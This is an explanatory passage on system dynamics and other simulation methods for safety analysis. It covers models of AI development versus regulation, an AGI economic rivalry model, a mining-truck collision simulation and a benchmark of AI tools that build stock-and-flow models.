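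The modellers left sensitivity analysis for future work because they had limited time and tools. They would treat a result that depends on precise settings as a sign of a modelling error, but here such a result could be correct, because the small model has a real tipping point at c = a. Near that point, a small change in c or a determines whether growth ever stops.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about the first reinforcing loop by estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic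 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Suppose regulators' speed (c) was 1.5 times that of AI development (a) before this acceleration, and that a then rose by the same factor as progress. At the low end of METR's interval, c would still be 1.15 times a, and capability would level off. At the central estimate, c would be 0.75 times a, and capability would grow exponentially. A modeller who used only the central estimate would miss the possibility that regulation still keeps up.

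The loop may also weaken as it runs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop alone does not determine the speed of growth, which may be limited by computing power, energy, data, slow experiments or diminishing returns. The small model has none of these limits, so only regulation can stop growth in it.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend a stricter way to handle missing data, in which modellers collect expert judgements through a structured procedure, test how well calibrated the experts are, and report the uncertainty explicitly. Petillo and colleagues could use this approach to estimate parameters such as the delay between an incident and a law.

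### Models with stronger analysis

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, goes further in testing its model's assumptions. It simulates two economies competing over AGI and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, which generates both experience and money for further investment.

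Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of settings drawn from wide ranges. In one group of results, technology spread to the follower and the gap closed. In the other, the feedback was strong enough for even a modest lead to grow into lasting dominance. Reinvestment alone could cause this, even without AI improving itself. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by acting later, which resembles the effect of delay in the capacity-limiter model.

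These wide ranges don't replace the missing data. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably. The model leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it describes economic rivalry and can't show whether regulation would prevent harm.

Other models focus on how soon AI could automate AI research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one, a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Such work could improve the capability part of the AI Safety Camp simulation, which would still need data on harm, public opinion and lawmaking.

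*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development and regulation for neglecting their social context. Petillo and colleagues do include public anger, activism and lobbying in their model, though with invented numbers. They present it mainly as an educational resource and secondarily as a research tool, and report no campaign or policy decision based on it.

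## How system dynamics compares with other safety methods

Researchers have applied system dynamics to safety since the 1980s, mostly to study people and organisations rather than autonomous machines. In *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, Shire, Jun and Robinson reviewed papers from 1984 to 2016. They searched four databases for papers that paired a term such as "system dynamics" or "stock and flow" with one such as "safety", "accident" or "errors", then looked for more in those papers' reference lists. They report 63 papers in the text but 40 in the abstract.

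Healthcare accounts for 25% of the papers, construction for 13%, and disasters, aviation and road traffic for 10% each. The rest cover fields such as mining, nuclear power and railways. The list omits the NASA models, CHAS, the search-robot model and Downes and Chung's drone, all of which existed by 2013, so it is a better guide to established industries than to automation.

Shire and colleagues also grouped the papers by the part of an organisation they mainly examined. Nearly half (46%) concerned management, including resources, culture and procedures, while only 5% concerned the operator's own errors and violations. In a 2002 model by Rudolph and Repenning, routine interruptions accumulate until they push an organisation past a tipping point, much as waiting alarms do in the alarm room.

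Stock-and-flow models appear in 78% of the papers Shire and colleagues reviewed. They conclude that researchers have applied system dynamics successfully, but they don't count how many of these models anyone validated, or by what method, so their conclusion gives little indication of how far to trust the results. They found only one model that covered four levels of an organisation, and few applied models in industries that constantly trade safety against other goals.

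### What simulation adds to a static analysis

Shire and colleagues compare system dynamics with STAMP and three other ways of analysing accidents:

- HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) sorts causes into fixed categories, from management decisions down to operators' mistakes.
- Rasmussen's risk management framework traces decisions through the levels of a society, from government to the workplace.
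- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ordinary variations in work that can combine and amplify one another.

These methods mostly produce a static description, whereas managers can use a simulation to try out a policy before adopting it.

Some of the other advantages that Shire and colleagues list are less convincing. A clear diagram can still depend on an expert's guesses, so presenting complex models visually does not overcome the reliance on expert judgement that they attribute to FRAM. They also say that system dynamics can work with limited data where STAMP needs a lot, but the Cairo oxygen model shows how much can then depend on a single estimate.

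### When the method suits a risk assessment

Gajdosz (2015), in *The role of System Dynamics in the analysis of Human and Organisational Factors*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, examines when the method is worth using. Gajdosz takes three questions from earlier work by Howick:

1. Does the situation contain feedback loops, and do they matter for the purpose of the study?
2. Does the situation change over time because of its own structure, and do those changes matter for the purpose?
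3. Is a model practical? The modeller should be able to picture the situation early on as stocks and flows, and have enough reliable information for the model to leave its users better off than they would be without one.

Almost every human decision belongs to some feedback loop, so whether to model the loops depends mostly on the purpose of the analysis. Analysts can usually treat human error as a random event when a plant needs a failure probability for its licence. Operators who want to control a plant's risks better need to know what drives the errors, so they should consider modelling the loops.

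Gajdosz adds that feedback matters most when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly in an organisation that stays roughly the same, as in maintenance and supervision. It matters less when an operator picks the wrong control and causes an explosion, because nobody gets a chance to learn from the result and choose again.

The second question excludes changes that come entirely from outside, such as a storm doubling the number of alarms. A backlog that speeds up its own growth counts, because it comes from the structure of the work.

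The third question is often the hardest. Stocks such as staff, experience and commitment to safety are easy to name, but figures for them may not exist, and experts may have to estimate them. Gajdosz thinks a simulation based on such estimates can still be useful, despite the objection that its results look more precise than they are, because it shows which estimates matter most and deserve more research. A diagram is usually enough to explain a past accident. Gajdosz built one for the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England, using the official investigation report.

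These questions would have raised doubts about some of the earlier cases. NASA was reorganising too fast to count as a stable organisation, the oxygen model contains no feedback in the hospital's response, and nobody has measured the main variables of the AI Safety Camp model.

### Averages and individual events

In the third question, Howick compares using a system dynamics model with using no model, but an analyst can also choose another kind of simulation. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, describe the main options. Discrete-event simulation, which Clare compared with CHAS, jumps from one event to the next. Agent-based simulation gives each person, vehicle or machine its own rules and lets them interact. Zech and David recommend system dynamics for a broad view of systems with feedback and delays, especially for long-term policy.

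Applied to the alarm room, the methods would answer different questions:

| Method | What it tracks | Question about the alarm room |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Average quantities and rates | Will the backlog keep growing after a surge ends? |
| Discrete-event simulation | Each alarm, and when staff reach it | How long might one urgent alarm wait? |
| Agent-based simulation | Each member of staff | What happens if one person starts silencing alarms and others copy the habit? |

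Averages can hide a danger completely. Suppose nine alarms an hour arrive in a room where staff can clear ten. With average flows, an empty backlog stays empty. But real alarms come in bunches. If they arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average number waiting or being dealt with:

average number = arrivals / (capacity − arrivals) = 9 / (10 − 9) = 9

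The backlog is above five alarms about half the time in this calculation, which leaves out the feedback loop. Waiting alarms slow the staff down, so a backlog of more than five keeps growing. With the loop included, a chance cluster of alarms would eventually start a runaway backlog, even in a room that looks safe on average.

An analyst could discover this by adding random arrivals to the stock-and-flow model or by adding the feedback loop to a discrete-event model. The choice is partly practical, because a discrete-event model can estimate individual waiting times but generally needs more data. A stock-and-flow model makes the loop easier to see, but some of the modellers in Shire and colleagues' review warn that its averages lose individual differences and outliers.

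Hybrid simulations combine these methods. Zech and David describe a simulation of a production system that modelled the flow of parts with discrete events and the individual machines with agents. Engineers could use it to test the control software before installing it. Combining methods makes a simulation more complex, because the modeller has to keep its components synchronised.

### Collisions between mining trucks

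Collisions depend on exactly when vehicles arrive. Suppose two roads cross in a mine, ten trucks an hour use each road, and each truck takes ten seconds to clear the junction. On average there are 0.056 trucks in the junction. If trucks arrive at random, two from different roads will be there together about once every 1.8 hours. If a dispatcher spaces them evenly and staggers the two roads by three minutes, this will never happen. A model that tracks only the average gives the same result for both, because the average is 0.056 either way.

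*A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete-event simulation to model an open-pit mine in Nevada. Each truck waits for a shovel, takes its load to a crusher or dump, and returns. When a truck reaches an intersection, the program checks whether another truck is there. If so, it records a possible collision, removes the trucks for repair and later returns them to work.

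For human drivers, the model uses this formula:

accident probability = experience factor × shift factor × accident rate

The accident rate comes from US mine records for 2009 to 2021. The table shows the average results for the morning shift with recently hired drivers, whom the researchers chose as the worst case.

| Fleet | Assumed cut in accidents for autonomous trucks | Simulated collision probability per year |
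|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | None | 20.9% |
| 20% autonomous | 85% | 18.8% |
| All autonomous | 99% | 1.7% |

Goli and colleagues report that full automation reduces the probability of a collision by about 92%. But they had assumed that it would prevent 99% of accidents, so the simulation can't show that autonomous trucks are safer. They also use an estimate that human error causes 85% of truck accidents in a way that assumes automation removes all human error and adds no new kinds of accident. Yet they cite a 2019 news report of two autonomous trucks colliding in heavy rain at an Australian mine. Their model leaves out weather, which can affect every truck in a fleet at once.

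The experience factors are also doubtful. They are 0.69 for drivers with up to five years' experience, 0.23 for the middle group and 0.08 for the most experienced. They add up to 1, which suggests that they are shares of past injuries. If so, the factor for new drivers may be high partly because there are so many of them, and it doesn't measure how dangerous each one is.

The ranking of intersections is the more useful result. In the simulations of all three fleets, the main crossing for trucks entering the mine had the most collisions and the intersection leading to the digging area had the second most, so the ranking depends little on the assumed benefits of automation. A mine could use it to decide where to reroute traffic or install proximity alarms first, although Goli and colleagues report no comparison with where trucks had actually collided.

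The probabilities for individual intersections are harder to interpret. The figure for the main crossing reaches 0.981, but the highest annual figure for the whole mine is 0.367, so the two can't be on the same scale.

Goli and colleagues also mention that people may become less vigilant as they come to rely on autonomous trucks. Vigilance would change gradually, and their discrete-event simulation has no variable for it. An analyst could model vigilance as a stock and use its value to set the accident probability in the simulation.

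### AI tools that build and check models

AI systems can now draft these models from a written description. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested how well they do it. BEAMS is an open project based at the University at Buffalo that sets benchmarks for AI modelling tools. It tests tools that draw causal loop diagrams, tools that build stock-and-flow models with equations, and tools that discuss an existing model with the user.

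Some tests describe causal links between things with nonsense names, so the AI has to use the text instead of prior knowledge. In the causal reasoning tests, the AI reads about a real situation and has to include every variable and link that experts consider essential. The table shows the range of scores across seven language models.

| Task | Number of tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams: turn sentences into causal links | 24 | 83–100% |
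| Diagrams: include the experts' essential causes | 3 | 0–33% |
| Equations: turn sentences into a model | 9 | 78–89% |
| Equations: include the experts' essential causes | 3 | 33–67% |
| Equations: find and fix errors | 7 | 0–43% |
| Discussion: explain a model's behaviour | 6 | 50–83% |
| Discussion: find and explain errors | 7 | 71–100% |

The best overall scores, each from a different language model, were 89% for diagrams, 63% for equations and 94% for discussion. The tested models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than today's leading ones, so newer models may do better. Some categories have very few tests. Causal reasoning has three, so one more correct answer raises the score by 33 points.

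Claude Opus 4.6 explained all seven errors when used as a discussion tool, but dealt with only three when used to build equations. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest passing the discussion tool's criticisms to the equation-building tool, with a human modeller still checking the result. This could catch many mistakes, but if the same language model runs both tools, both may fail to detect the same missing cause.

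A single wrong sign could undermine a safety argument. In the alarm room, each waiting alarm lowers the clearance rate. If an AI tool reversed that link, the equation would become:

growth of backlog = 12 − (10 + 0.2 × backlog) = 2 − 0.2 × backlog

The backlog would then level off at ten instead of growing ever faster. After four hours the faulty model gives a backlog of 5.9, while the correct one gives 10.7. Routine verification would not reveal the mistake, because the units would still agree and the computer would solve the equation correctly. A safety team using the faulty model could conclude that the room needs no extra staff.

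The causal reasoning tests would penalise a reversed sign on an essential link, but not extra variables or links. An AI tool could therefore pass them while adding a plausible balancing loop that doesn't exist in the real system, which could make a dangerous system look stable.

A good explanation doesn't rule out such errors either. In the explanation tests, the tool receives the model and an analysis of which loops dominate and when. A high score shows that the tool can describe the model accurately, even if the model is wrong.

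### When an analysis counts as evidence

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn of a similar problem with STAMP. AUC is a common measure of an AI model's performance, and they argue that good performance doesn't make the system around the model safe. They recommend STAMP because it covers managers, regulators and organisations as well as the technology. But any analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws, and a more detailed analysis may make people more likely to treat passing it as proof of safety.

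A measure inside the boundary can also be a poor proxy for what matters. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to represent how ill they were. Black patients in the US had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

Kroll and colleagues say it is still unclear whether STAMP works as well for AI. Engineers write down what a conventional controller should do, whereas developers often specify an AI system by giving it examples. Analysts may therefore find it harder to predict which commands the AI system will give in an unfamiliar situation.

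Standards only partly specify what engineers must prove about a simulation. Zech and David describe two standards for digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines kept up to date with live data. ISO 23247-1 calls for simulation models that engineers can reuse and update over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 30173 calls for simulation services that work across different fields. A model could meet those requirements and still misrepresent the machine. Zech and David list several remaining problems, including calibrating models of safety-critical systems, keeping them accurate as equipment wears, and simulating faults such as failed sensors or cyberattacks.

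The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but organisations have to work out how to apply it. Kroll and colleagues say that emerging AI standards mostly cover how components behave or how reliable they are, not how they interact. The FAA's guidance for large aircraft is closer to what is needed for a simulation, because a manufacturer would have to justify the model's assumptions.

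Kroll and colleagues discuss a more demanding approach, the assurance case. An organisation makes a limited claim about safety, specifies the evidence for it, and can name who is responsible for challenging it. In the alarm room, the claim might be that with twelve alarms an hour and an empty backlog at the start, no alarm will wait more than an hour during the first three hours. The stock-and-flow model roughly supports this claim if alarms arrive evenly. A critic could ask for measurements of how fast staff work at different backlogs, a comparison with alarm logs that the modeller had not used, and a discrete-event simulation with random arrivals, which could well refute the claim.

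The critic also needs enough independence and influence to affect the decision. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather made the rockets more dangerous, but NASA launched anyway.
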